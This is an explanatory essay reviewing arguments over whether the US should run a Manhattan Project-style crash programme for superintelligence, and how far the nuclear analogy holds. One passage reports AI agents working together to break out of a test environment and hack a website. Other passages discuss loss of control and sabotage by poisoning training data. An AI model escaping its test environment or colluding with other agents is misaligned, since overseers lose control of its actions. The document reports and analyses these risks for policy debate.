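Some critics of a crash programme for superintelligence think the Manhattan Project is quite a good comparison. They accept that superintelligence might matter as much as the bomb did and that countries might race for it, and conclude that the United States should try to prevent that race. Gibbons (2026) makes a different objection in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, rejecting the nuclear comparison altogether.

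### The Manhattan trap

A month after the commission asked Congress for an AGI programme, two AI policy researchers published the most careful version of the warning. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, don't try to settle how soon superintelligence will arrive or how hard it will be to control. They take the premises of people who want a race and ask what else follows from them:

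1. The first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage.
2. States act above all to survive.
3. Their leaders understand what superintelligence could do.

Premise 1 sets two demanding conditions. The advantage has to arrive suddenly, because rivals could match a gradual improvement, or see it coming and interfere. It also has to defeat nuclear deterrence, because a country that can still destroy American cities is not at America's mercy. AGI might meet neither condition. Katzke and Futerman suggest that a country might benefit from AGI by spreading it through its economy, even if another country built it first. This is a problem for the commission, because its stated goal was AGI.

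If all three premises hold, a race could start a war. Chinese leaders who thought an American project was about to make their nuclear weapons useless would see it as a threat to their country's survival and might attack before it was finished. They could use cyberattacks or conventional missiles against data centres and chip factories, hoping that Washington would not risk nuclear war by retaliating. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which countries that were behind regularly turned to military force. However, a war game is mostly evidence of what its players find plausible, and no country attacked the original Manhattan Project, although spies infiltrated it.

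They consider three ways in which the United States might race without much risk of war, and reject each of them:

- China might not realize how important superintelligence is. But then China would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either.
- The United States might hide its progress. But its use of electricity, its purchases and the movements of its researchers would probably give it away.
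- China might expect to win. But then the race would be so close that neither side could afford to slow down for safety, and the United States would not have the secure lead that Aschenbrenner was counting on.

Espionage creates a further dilemma. If Chinese spies can steal the work, the United States will be helping China keep up, and if they can't, China will have more reason to attack. This slightly oversimplifies the problem, because spies can also steal part of the work. Ord (2022) describes the success of Soviet spying on the wartime bomb programmes as dramatic. The spying helped Moscow catch up, though not at once.

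The same premises make losing control of the AI more dangerous. A system that could defeat a great power's armed forces would also threaten the country that built it if its builders could not control it. Control would also be harder, because the sudden jump in ability that premise 1 requires would probably come from AI systems improving AI, and researchers would have little time to adapt their safety methods. *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026) recounts a small example of AI agents getting past their controls, in which OpenAI's agents worked together to break out of a test environment and hack the website Hugging Face.

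Katzke and Futerman also worry that anyone who controlled an AI strong enough to overpower China could use it to overpower Congress and the courts. Aschenbrenner trusts American institutions to restrain the government, and they did survive the secret bomb project. But a president with atomic bombs still needs officials, soldiers and police to carry out orders. An AI that could do their work would remove much of that restraint.

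### A trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman think a race to superintelligence is not inevitable, because countries face what they call a trust dilemma. They argue that even the winner would face war, loss of control or tyranny, so each country would rather have no race than win one, and should race only if it expects the other to. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other side does, so both race even though both would prefer that neither did.

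They illustrate it with made-up payoffs, where a higher number is better. In each pair below, the first number is for the United States and the second is for China (Katzke and Futerman print the pairs the other way round):

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| United States races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 10 for holding back too and only 2 for racing. If China races, the United States gets 0 for holding back and 1 for racing. Each country therefore does best by copying the other, and there are two stable outcomes, one in which both hold back and a much worse one in which both race. Replacing each 2 with a 12 would turn this into a prisoner's dilemma, because each country would then do better by racing whatever the other did.

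The table also shows how much trust the United States needs for holding back to be the better choice. Suppose it thinks China will hold back with probability *p*. On average, holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better whenever *p* is more than one-ninth, or about 11 per cent. This is the idea behind Katzke and Futerman's claim that even far from perfect inspections could make an agreement work.

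The 11 per cent figure depends heavily on the scores in the table, where a country that holds back while its rival races ends up only one point worse off than if both had raced. An American official who thought Chinese superintelligence would end American independence might score that outcome at −50 instead of 0. The United States would then have to be more than 86 per cent sure that China was holding back before it made sense to do the same. The trust dilemma would remain, but it would be much harder to escape.

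The difficulty also appears in one of Katzke and Futerman's own examples, in which the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If American leaders consider the two outcomes equally bad, they will build superintelligence, even though they are 80 per cent confident that China would not. The example leaves out the risks of war and of tyranny at home, and adding them could reverse the decision. But no government can estimate any of these figures with much confidence.

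The conclusion also requires leaders who would prefer no race to victory. Premise 2 more or less guarantees this by assuming that states want only to survive. A leader who wanted to dominate the world, or who thought superintelligence would be easy to control, might value victory at more than 10. Katzke and Futerman make a good argument that a race is not inevitable, but their argument that real governments would avoid one is weaker.

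Their reasoning doesn't imply that Roosevelt was wrong to build the bomb. According to the table, someone who is sure that the other side is racing should race too. Roosevelt believed that Germany was already racing, and he could not realistically have sent inspectors to Berlin in 1942. The United States and China, by contrast, are not at war and can still negotiate.

Negotiating an agreement would be hard, because inspections that verify a treaty can also reveal a country's military secrets. Katzke and Futerman accept that this rules out a treaty on AI in general, since armies and civilians use much the same systems. They think a superintelligence project would be easier to police because it would need enormous data centres and would not yet be part of the economy. A shorter version of their argument, AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National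 Security* (2025), proposes talks between the United States and China that might lead to an inspection agency like the one for nuclear energy.

That distinction is harder to draw in late 2026. The companies closest to building superintelligence also sell their models to businesses and government departments, often from the same data centres. Inspectors would have to tell work on superintelligence from ordinary commercial service. A government that agreed to hold back would also be restricting some of its most valuable companies.

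### Sabotage

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, joined Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI, in publishing another argument against a crash programme. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) supports competing with China, and calls for more American chip factories and drones and for AI in the armed forces. But it argues that China would see a Manhattan Project and sabotage it.

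They imagine the government gathering chips and leading researchers in a desert compound. Satellites could easily find the site, and missiles could hit it. Many of the researchers would have to be Chinese nationals, because many of the best people in the field are. China would not wait quietly for the project to succeed, or for the Americans to lose control of what they had built.

Hendrycks and his co-authors think that rivals already have the means to disable each other's projects. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. A rival could escalate roughly as follows:

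1. Spy on the developer's messages, staff and buildings.
2. Sabotage the work secretly, for example by corrupting the training data so that the finished model performs badly.
3. Attack the cooling systems or power stations openly with cyberweapons.
4. Bomb the data centres.
5. Threaten or attack targets that have nothing to do with AI.

The United States could bury its data centres, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would take three to five times as long as normal construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal employees could still get in. Harris and Harris were just as worried about sabotage, but they wanted to secure the project and begin operations against China's projects first.

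Governments do consider attacking a rival's project, but they may decide to live with the weapon instead. Hendrycks and his co-authors mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It didn't do so, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

If China feared an American superintelligence enough to attack a government compound, it would have much the same reason to attack a company's data centre. A declared national project would be more provocative, because its purpose would be to gain power over China, and it might put more of the work in one place. But the threat of sabotage is mostly an argument against anyone trying to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, and only partly an argument for leaving the work to companies.

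Hendrycks and his co-authors also disagree with Katzke and Futerman about treaties. Hendrycks's group expects countries to break any agreement that has no threat of force behind it, because armed forces want the abilities that a treaty would ban. The group would use the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections, whereas Katzke and Futerman hope that fear of the race itself would be enough.

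### Seven ways to fail

Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that wants a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI development. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, looked at what would have to go right for an American national project to succeed. They list seven ways it could fail, roughly in the order in which they might occur:

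1. China overtakes the United States.
2. Terrorists or hostile states get hold of dangerous AI and use it, perhaps to make a biological weapon.
3. The project provokes a war, or the two countries sabotage each other's work.
4. Progress stalls because the project runs out of compute or because current methods stop working.
5. The project builds an AI with the wrong goals and loses control of it.
6. The AI works but gives no decisive advantage, for instance because other countries can still retaliate with nuclear weapons.
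7. Someone uses the AI to seize power, or the government is too worried about abuse to use it at all.

Barnett and Scher don't put probabilities on these failures. Even if the project had a 90 per cent chance of avoiding each one independently, it would have only a 48 per cent chance of avoiding all seven. The chances aren't in fact independent, and avoiding one failure can make another more likely. Taking more time to make the AI safe, for example, gives China more time to catch up. But some failures would be much less serious than others. If progress stalled, the country would mainly have wasted a lot of money.

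They also compare the national project with other ways of governing AI. They rate its risks of loss of control, war and permanent bad government as high, and its risk of misuse as low. They don't think today's arrangement, which leaves the work to lightly regulated companies, is safe either. They rate its risks of loss of control and misuse as high, and its risks of war and bad government as medium. These ratings are the judgements of people who already expect superintelligence to kill everyone unless the world changes course.

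Barnett and Scher do see one advantage in a national project. A government that had brought all the developers together would have fewer to stop if it decided the work was too dangerous. They hope a project's leaders would notice the danger and start working on a halt instead.

The Manhattan Project suggests that a project to beat China could find new reasons to continue if China turned out not to be racing. Klare (2025) points out in *Trump’s AI Deregulation Is His Oppenheimer Moment* that Oppenheimer and the other leaders of Los Alamos sped up the work after Germany's defeat had removed its original purpose, even though many scientists opposed using the bomb on Japan. The war with Japan gave the leaders another reason to continue.

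### Secrecy and the scientists' responsibility

Other critics make a moral case. Eric Ross, a doctoral student in history, wrote *No, We Don't Need a New Manhattan Project for AI* for Common Dreams after the Energy Department called for one on social media. He argues that wartime secrecy suppressed dissent among the scientists, bred fear and weakened democracy. He instead proposes a worldwide effort to bring technology under democratic control and keep it out of military hands.

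The war offers good evidence for Ross's point about dissent. In 1945 Leo Szilard, who had done much to start the project, drafted a petition urging President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan. The petition had to go through the Army, and Truman almost certainly did not see it before the attacks. The secrecy also affected what the public learned afterwards. Drollette (2026), in *The Manhattan Project first created the Bomb. Then they created its story*, describes how the project co-opted the press and played down the victims' suffering.

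Ross also recalls the physicist Arthur Compton's reaction in 1942 to the possibility that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Compton remembered thinking it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. The project went ahead because calculations suggested the danger was tiny. Hendrycks and his co-authors write that Compton had set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million, and they fear that officials in an AI race might accept a risk above 10 per cent. No one can yet calculate the danger from superintelligence the way physicists calculated the danger of igniting the atmosphere. Ball (2026), in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, rejects the idea that AI could destroy humanity at all.

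The Common Dreams essay *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (4 December 2026) argues that scientists have considerable influence and therefore a heavy moral and political responsibility. The wartime record suggests that their influence is greatest early on. Szilard helped persuade Roosevelt to take the bomb seriously in 1939, but in 1945 he could not get Truman to read a petition.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat had even less effect on the project, which continued after he left Los Alamos late in 1944. He left when he learned that Germany was no longer likely to build a bomb, and he kept his real reasons from his colleagues. Ross calls him the only scientist to resign on ethical grounds.

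By contrast, Jacob Coxon, who trained models at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and wrote publicly that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" (Philbrick 2026). Within days, according to Thompson, dozens of politicians in the United States and abroad were calling for new safety rules. Coxon could speak out because Anthropic is a private company, whereas a researcher in a secret government laboratory might have gone to prison for it. Anyone who thinks scientists should restrain the race therefore has a good reason to oppose moving them into a new Los Alamos.

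### Why the builders went on

The legal scholar Roberto Tallarita wanted to know why people would build something they thought could wipe out humanity. For *Why would anyone build it?* (2026), he searched Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* for answers and found several that sounded like what AI developers say today.

One argument was that nobody can stop science. Oppenheimer said that people find the deep things in science because it is possible to find them. Tallarita points out that if this is right, it is pointless to ask whether anyone should build the bomb or superintelligence. But discovering that a uranium nucleus can split is very different from building a bomb, which took a huge industrial effort. Even if the discovery was inevitable, the Manhattan Project was a choice. Superintelligence is likely to depend on spending and construction too, and governments can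 influence both.

Another reason for building the bomb was that the enemy would build one. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, physicists working in Britain, wrote that the bomb might be unsuitable for their side to use because it would kill so many civilians. But they thought Germany might be developing one, and that the best answer would be to threaten Germany with the same weapon. James Chadwick, who later led the British scientists on the Manhattan Project, realized in 1941 that some country was bound to build the bomb. He began taking sleeping pills, and in 1969 he said he had not missed a night since.

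Many people who want an AI race, including Torres and Kuiken, fear that an enemy will build superintelligence first. Frisch and Peierls had a similar fear about Germany and the atomic bomb, but the comparison isn't exact. A British bomb could have deterred Germany even if Germany had built one first. If superintelligence gives the first country a decisive advantage, building it second may be useless as a deterrent, so the pressure to hurry is greater.

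Tallarita also found that countries wanted the bomb for prestige, which seems more relevant to governments than to programmers. Some people who understood the danger never quite believed in it, and Tallarita admits the same of himself. He read about the dangers of superintelligence in 2015 and has warned his friends about AI for years, but the possibility that it will kill everyone has not changed how he lives.

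He concludes that if superintelligence is possible, people will very probably build it, which is discouraging for those who want to stop. But explaining why people went on doesn't show that they had to, and governments can reduce the fear of an enemy if they can find out what the other side is doing.

### The advocates' reply

The advocates' best answer is that the United States can stop only its own work. If it holds back and China doesn't, China may take the lead, and the world would then face the same dangers with a dictatorship in charge. This is a serious objection to Ross, who wants the race to stop but doesn't explain how to make China stop too. It applies much less to Katzke and Futerman, who want both countries to hold back under inspection and agree that racing is better than holding back alone.

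As a middle course, Washington could decline to start a Manhattan Project without giving up the lead, at least for now, because American companies are already ahead. The advocates' answer is strongest against an American-only ban on advanced AI, which few of these critics propose.

The advocates can also say that the bomb turned out better than its critics feared. The great powers have not fought a full-scale war with one another since 1945, and nuclear weapons may well be part of the reason. Tallarita thinks this plausible, and even AI Frontiers credits mutual vulnerability with preventing great-power conflict for decades. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years and did not use them to conquer anyone, which somewhat supports Aschenbrenner's trust in American government.

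But it was a dangerous peace. President Kennedy put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at between one in three and even. If his guess was anywhere near right, the world was partly lucky, and the good outcome isn't strong evidence that the next arms race will end as well. Tooze (2026) complains in *Against historic normalization* that people like such comparisons because they already know the story ended tolerably.

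The long peace also began to depend on deterrence only after the Soviet Union had its own bomb, because each side could then destroy the other. A race for a decisive advantage in AI would be an attempt to escape that mutual vulnerability. The history of nuclear deterrence is therefore a better argument for keeping level with China than for trying to gain power over it.

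## The case that the comparison misleads

Katzke and Futerman think building superintelligence could resemble building the bomb, which is why they want to avoid it. But some historians and security scholars think the two differ so much that the Manhattan Project is a poor guide to AI policy, whether as a model or as a warning.

### A phrase for every cause

The historian Alex Wellerstein was tired of calls for a new Manhattan Project long before the current AI race. Wellerstein (2013), in *We Don’t Need Another Manhattan Project*, wrote that somebody called for one almost every week, for cancer, solar power, cybersecurity or even nutritional supplements. Using Google's collection of digitized books, he found that Americans seldom used the phrase this way during the Cold War, and that this use spread after the Soviet Union fell.

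People who invoked the Manhattan Project mostly meant a big government investment. Wellerstein thought they should consider what the project was really like, starting with its secrecy, which shut out Congress as well as the enemy. Vannevar Bush warned Roosevelt that it would be "ruinous" to defend the budget before an appropriations committee, so the first money came from the president's discretionary funds. Bush guessed that the bomb would cost $400 million, and it cost about five times as much. Officials began the work to deter a German bomb, but came to assume that they would use their own whether or not the enemy had one. Only a handful of people had considered what would follow, so the United States came out of the war with no coherent policy on atomic energy and with officials who expected their monopoly to last.

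Wellerstein also corrects the popular picture of the Manhattan Project as a triumph of pure science. About 80 per cent of the money went to the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, and 4 per cent to Los Alamos, where Oppenheimer's physicists worked.

These points are about the 1940s, so AI's progress since 2013 hasn't made them outdated. They count most against people who use the name "Manhattan Project" loosely. Wright invoked it in public while defending a lean budget before Congress, and Groves did neither. But Wellerstein allows an exception for a threat as grave as a Nazi bomb seemed to be. Kuiken and Aschenbrenner would answer that a Chinese superintelligence is such a threat, and a general objection to the phrase doesn't prove them wrong.

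### Five differences and one likeness

The historian Joseph Martin and the philosopher Marta Halina looked at AI in particular in 2019, three years before ChatGPT. Martin and Halina, in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, gave five reasons why the bomb project succeeded so quickly, and argued that none of them properly applied to AI:

1. Physicists had done the hard scientific work before the project began.
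2. The technical problem was narrow and clear.
3. Scientists fleeing Europe had joined a strong new generation of American physicists, and the war let the government put most of the relevant experts to work on one goal.
4. The government spent the equivalent of about $30 billion on a single project.
5. The scientists were terrified that Hitler would get the bomb first.

Martin and Halina wrote that no AI project came near the cost of the bomb. That is out of date, because America's biggest technology companies were due to spend roughly 20 times as much on AI infrastructure in 2026 alone. The point about people still holds. AI researchers work for competing companies, and many would be appalled if the government took them from their jobs and shut them in a remote laboratory.

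In 2019, Martin and Halina could say that worries about AI didn't reach the level of wartime fears. The heads of the main AI companies now warn of catastrophe, but the people who are afraid disagree about what to fear. Someone who mainly fears China will want to speed up AI development, while someone who mainly fears the AI itself will probably want to slow it down. Fear of Germany gave the wartime scientists a much simpler reason to hurry.

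Martin and Halina accept only one similarity, which is that the people who build a technology often have little say in how others use it. In 1945 a group of physicists in Chicago wrote the Franck Report, which urged the government not to use the bomb militarily and predicted an arms race. The government used the bomb anyway. AI companies have a little more say than those physicists did because they own what they make, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed.

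### Whether the science is ready

The points about known science and a clear problem matter most, because they help explain why a crash programme worked. Martin and Halina say the project needed very little new nuclear physics. That is slightly too strong, since Fermi didn't produce a chain reaction until December 1942, after the Army had taken over. But physicists already knew that enough of the right metal, packed into a small enough space, would explode.

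In 2019 nobody understood intelligence as well as the Manhattan Project's scientists had understood nuclear physics, and Martin and Halina concluded that a crash programme for AI would be a much riskier investment. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, agreed that AI was probably not ready for such a programme, but asked how anyone could tell when it was.

Levin and Maas imagine a government that spends 40 per cent of its national income on military nuclear physics in 1932. It would probably still have had no bomb by 1935, because nobody knew how to divide up the job. Ten years later physicists could break it into parts that different teams could work on at the same time, such as separating the uranium, working the metal and designing the explosives. Levin and Maas call the extent to which a problem can be divided like this its "surface area". Extra money speeds up work on a problem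 with a large surface area, but does little when the surface area is small and progress depends on a few brilliant people having the right ideas in the right order. They call the period when a huge engineering effort could finish the job within a few years the "runway".

Levin and Maas proposed six kinds of evidence that a field has reached its runway. By late 2026 AI shows most of them:

| Evidence | AI in late 2026 |
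|---|---|
| Researchers have split the goal into clear sub-problems | Partly. Developers have methods that they can extend, but no agreed list of what is missing |
| They can estimate what extra resources will achieve | Partly. They can forecast how well a larger model will predict text, but are less sure what it will be able to do |
| Progress depends heavily on things that money can buy | Yes. Companies have used more chips and electricity to make better models |
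| Teams can try several approaches at once | Yes. Competing laboratories already do |
| Tests give quick results | Yes for software, where a computer can often check the answer, but less so for work in the physical world |
| Companies and governments act as if the goal is close | Companies do, but Washington has not started an AGI project |

In 2020, Levin and Maas thought AI had not reached the runway, partly because no laboratory had even a few billion dollars a year. That is no longer true. They also thought it possible, though less likely, that larger versions of existing methods would be enough. That possibility has held up much better than the idea that researchers must understand intelligence before they can build it, since models have kept improving even though nobody has a full theory of how they work.

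The behaviour of companies and governments is the least reliable evidence that a sprint to AGI is possible, because they can be wrong. In 1983 the Pentagon's research agency began the Strategic Computing Initiative, a ten-year programme that spent about $100 million a year on what people would now call AGI. Levin and Maas think the agency wrongly believed that such a sprint was already possible. They also expect a government that thinks it can sprint to AGI to assume that its rivals can too, and to start at once even if it isn't sure.

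The missing theory still matters for safety because researchers don't know how to guarantee that a much more capable model will stay under control. A crash programme might therefore reach its goal before anyone knew whether the result was safe to use.

The objection from known science is therefore much weaker, but this helps the case for a government project less than it might seem to. Levin and Maas estimated that an effort on the scale of the bomb would cost about $80 billion a year, and they thought only a few rich countries could pay for it. Private companies now spend several times as much. If AI has reached its runway, companies are already advancing quickly, and a government programme would have to contribute something other than money.

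### Whether there is a finish line

After the Trinity test in July 1945, everyone on the Manhattan Project knew that it had succeeded. Martin and Halina doubted that people would recognize AGI so easily, because scientists who study animals can't agree on how to test for general intelligence. *The Myth of the AI Race*, in *Foreign Affairs*, criticizes the Trump administration for treating AI as a contest with one finish line and one winner.

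Managers of a crash programme need to know what they are building and when to stop, and a government that wants to reach a goal first also needs to know what that goal is.

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), the security scholars Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn explain why AI may not have a finish line. They point out that a country either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, and that even an old, crude bomb has enormous effects on international politics. The value of AI, by contrast, rises gradually with its performance, as the value of engines or machine guns does. A country with the second-best models would still get much of the benefit.

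Horowitz and Kahn consider AI a general-purpose technology, whose effects come from use across the whole economy. Electricity is the usual example. In *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable*, Tabarrok similarly described AGI as "intelligence on tap" that thousands of industries would combine with their own tools. Martin and Halina preferred to compare AI with the electrical grid. It would be odd to describe building the grid as a race that one country won. Private companies started it and built it piecemeal, people argued about who should control it, and it needed regulation before it could work on a large scale.

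It might also be hard to tell when a rival had succeeded. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* recalls that the United States learned of the first Soviet bomb in 1949 from radioactive particles caught in paper filters on British and American weather aircraft. Even then, some senior officials in Washington didn't want to believe the Soviets had a bomb. No filter will detect a superintelligence, and even the country that built one might not recognize it for a while.

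Horowitz and Kahn admit that superintelligence could be an exception, because it might give its builder a lasting advantage. That possibility worries people like Torres, so the end-point objection is stronger against a race to somewhat better AI than against a race to superintelligence. A government could also choose a measurable goal, such as an AI system that does the whole job of a team of AI researchers. It would then know when its programme had finished, though not whether it had gained a lasting lead.

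The bomb race also had a less definite end than the objection implies. The Manhattan Project had a clear end point, but the competition continued after it. The Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb in 1949, and both countries went on to build hydrogen bombs.

### Private profit and comforting stories

The economic historian Adam Tooze thinks the most important difference between the Manhattan Project and AI is who pays for the technology and who profits from it. He made the argument in an October 2026 Financial Times column, which also appeared in Arabic as *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* (Tooze, 2026). The Manhattan Project was a model of state-run industrial policy, and it began an era of government-funded research at big universities. Private companies developed AI out of the technology and business of search engines and advertising. They first paid for it from their own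 cash, but turned to Wall Street as the race to AGI became more expensive.

Tooze acknowledges that people made money from nuclear weapons. He cites a Brookings Institution estimate that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion, in 1990s dollars, on the nuclear arms race between 1940 and 1996. Much of it went to private contractors, who did their best to keep officials in Washington alarmed. But the government ran the overall effort, whereas the leading figures in AI are business people with enormous conflicts of interest.

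When the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warn of existential risk and ask for limits on the pace of AI, people suspect that they want regulations to protect their companies from competition. The Manhattan Project scientists who wrote the Franck Report had no such commercial interest, so their warnings about the bomb were not open to the same suspicion.

Private finance may also make AI harder to stop. In his newsletter, Tooze passes on Esteban Actis's point that cancelling the Manhattan Project in 1942 would have done nothing to the American economy. Actis thinks that halting the AI boom in 2026 would wreck it, so nobody has any incentive to slow it down. That is a good reason to expect resistance to a halt, but "nobody" goes too far, since some AI executives have themselves asked for a slowdown. Projects without shareholders can also outlast their purpose, as the Manhattan Project did when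 it continued after Germany's surrender.

Tooze also objects that people take comfort from stories whose endings they know. A speaker who compares the present with fascism or the nuclear arms race can imply a good outcome without promising one. People also talk about the Manhattan Project more readily than about Hiroshima. Tooze worries that they will underestimate the danger and, above all, fail to notice how new their situation is. Comparison with the Manhattan Project can also make the danger seem too small, because the first atomic bombs could destroy cities but not civilization. The threat to humanity as a whole arrived with the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s.

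This describes Trump's executive order fairly well, since the order borrows the Manhattan Project's urgency and ambition and leaves out the bombing. But it doesn't describe everyone who makes the comparison. In 2023 people mostly brought up Oppenheimer to raise alarm about AI, and Katzke and Futerman don't find the comparison soothing either. Tooze himself, after explaining what is wrong with such analogies, compares AI to a mixture of *Dr. Strangelove*, *Wall Street* and *The Big Short*.

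### Who decides to release an AI model

Gibbons counts the nuclear comparison as the winner among more than fifty analogies for AI, including electricity and contact with extraterrestrials. She thinks analysts have neglected three parts of it: command and control, safety, and the Manhattan Project framing. In her view, examining them more closely shows that the US government needs space and time to deal with the threats from advanced AI. Both would be hard to get in a crash programme.

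Gibbons does find the comparison useful up to a point when it comes to command. Only the president can order the launch of American nuclear weapons, and he can do it from anywhere in the world. The head of an AI company can similarly make a decision that may eventually harm millions of people. Gibbons cites polling that shows most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority, and some members of Congress have proposed limits on his power to use nuclear weapons first.

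A nuclear launch and an AI release cause harm differently. Nuclear missiles could kill huge numbers of people within half an hour of the president's order. When an executive releases an AI model, any harm comes later, from people who use it to plan a cyberattack, for example, or make a biological weapon. Requiring a second person to approve each release might prevent some reckless decisions, but it wouldn't control what millions of users did afterwards. The Manhattan Project offers no guidance on controlling those users, because the government never sold the bomb to the public.

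Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue in *AI and the A-bomb* that AI is harder to control than nuclear technology. A country can run a nuclear power station without enriching uranium to bomb grade, so inspectors have a fairly clear line to watch. AI has no such line, since a system that helps chemists discover drugs might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Private firms also dominate the field. In 2023 they built 51 notable machine-learning models, and governments built two. Once a company releases a model for download, users can cheaply retrain it to remove its safeguards.

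These scholars disagree about how well governments can restrict access to AI's physical inputs. Horowitz and Kahn say AI has no equivalent of plutonium or enriched uranium, a scarce ingredient that governments can keep from others. They accept that advanced chips come close, but point to smuggling into China and expect Chinese companies to catch up eventually. Klyman and Piliero are more hopeful about controlling chips, and count the need for physical inputs as one of the few important similarities between AI and nuclear weapons. If they are right, governments could copy some nuclear controls even though AI is a very different technology.

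### What a partial analogy can still do

Klyman and Piliero list ten similarities and ten differences between AI and nuclear weapons. They think the differences matter more, but they still borrow ideas from the nuclear age. The United States shared with the Soviet Union the technology for locks that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without the right code. Each country was safer if the other's weapons were secure. The same reasoning could apply to a method for keeping AI under control, whether or not AI resembles a bomb in any other way.

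Several other comparisons are narrow enough to survive the objections. Tallarita uses the bomb to explain why people build things that frighten them, and the differences between uranium and software hardly affect that explanation. LaRoche and Panda's *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026) argues that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than designing international frameworks, and that the same was true of nuclear weapons. The Modern War Institute article recommends Cold War writing on deterrence because it is the richest source strategists have on rivals who can destroy each other.

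Even a narrow lesson from the Manhattan Project can be wrong. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America’s Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) says the project's real lessons were talent and steady research funding, and that China is applying them while America risks forgetting them. The lesson about talent fits the history, since refugees from Europe contributed so much. The lesson about steady funding fits less well, because the project was a sudden burst of spending, and Wellerstein notes that its expensive plants and laboratories declined after the war.

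The fullest defence of partial analogies comes from Sophia Hatz, a researcher at Uppsala University. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, searched academic databases and the web for work in English, and also followed up references. She selected 43 works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and explicitly drew on nuclear history. They fall into four areas:

- **The early years of a powerful technology.** Scholars disagree about secrecy. Some also study the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected it, apparently because it would have preserved the American lead.
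- **International security.** Most scholars think competition over AI as a whole isn't an arms race, because AI has so many uses besides weapons. They do see a risk of arms races in military AI.
- **Treaties and institutions.** Many works consider a version of the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI, but most also stress that software is harder to inspect than nuclear material.
- **Safety rules within a country.** This work is the most optimistic. One proposal, borrowed from nuclear power, would make developers show that their risks are below a set limit before they go ahead.

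Hatz finds that a comparison can be useful even if the two technologies are quite different. It can supply concepts, such as deterrence, and it can make ambitious proposals seem less outlandish, because governments in the 1940s seriously discussed giving up control of atomic energy. It can also show what won't work, since finding out why nuclear inspections would fail for AI teaches us something about AI.

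This is a good answer to critics who think a list of differences settles the matter. But Hatz left out works that discussed the analogy without enough attention to a nuclear case, and works that made no recommendations for AI. Her sample therefore favours scholars who thought nuclear history was worth studying in detail, and it can't show how often the comparison misleads people. Much of the research also concerns treaties and regulation after 1945, not the wartime project. A scholar who examines the differences at length is much less likely to be misled than a politician who briefly mentions the Manhattan Project before discussing the budget.

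### Evidence of influence

Hatz examined how scholars use the nuclear comparison. The review has no experimental results on whether the comparison changes people's minds, so it does not estimate how much wartime language affects opinion. Researchers could test this with a survey experiment, showing one random group a proposal for AI spending that mentions the Manhattan Project, showing another the same proposal without the mention, and comparing support in the two groups.

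Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* offers some journalistic evidence about the broader idea of an AI race. It describes the National Security Commission on AI, which Eric Schmidt chaired and which included many people from the industry. In 2021 the commission warned about China's progress and called for more research money, a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending, closer ties with AI companies and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. Transformer credits the commission's report with a lasting influence on policy and on the choice of people to carry it out.

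That account makes influence plausible, but it can't separate the effect of the language from that of China's actual progress, which would have worried officials anyway. It also concerns a race with China in general, so it offers little evidence about Second World War analogies. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) suggests that the race idea persists partly because the leading AI companies really are competing for market share, and it is tempting to imagine their countries in the same position. The school thinks this idea harms countries other than the United States and China, because it makes their national interest in AI look like a matter of choosing sides.

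The Manhattan Project comparison has spread through Washington, but Congress has neither funded an AGI programme nor agreed to the White House's full funding request for the Genesis Mission.

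## Whether the AI effort resembles a wartime project in size, money and command

The American AI effort is already bigger, as a share of the economy, than the Manhattan Project was, but Congress has paid for very little of it.

### Size as a share of the economy

Prices have risen and the economy has grown since the 1940s, so the fairest comparison is spending as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* puts the Manhattan Project's spending in its peak year at 0.4 per cent of American GDP. The same share of the 2025 economy was about $122 billion, according to Berg and Ho's *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (2025), written for the research group Epoch AI.

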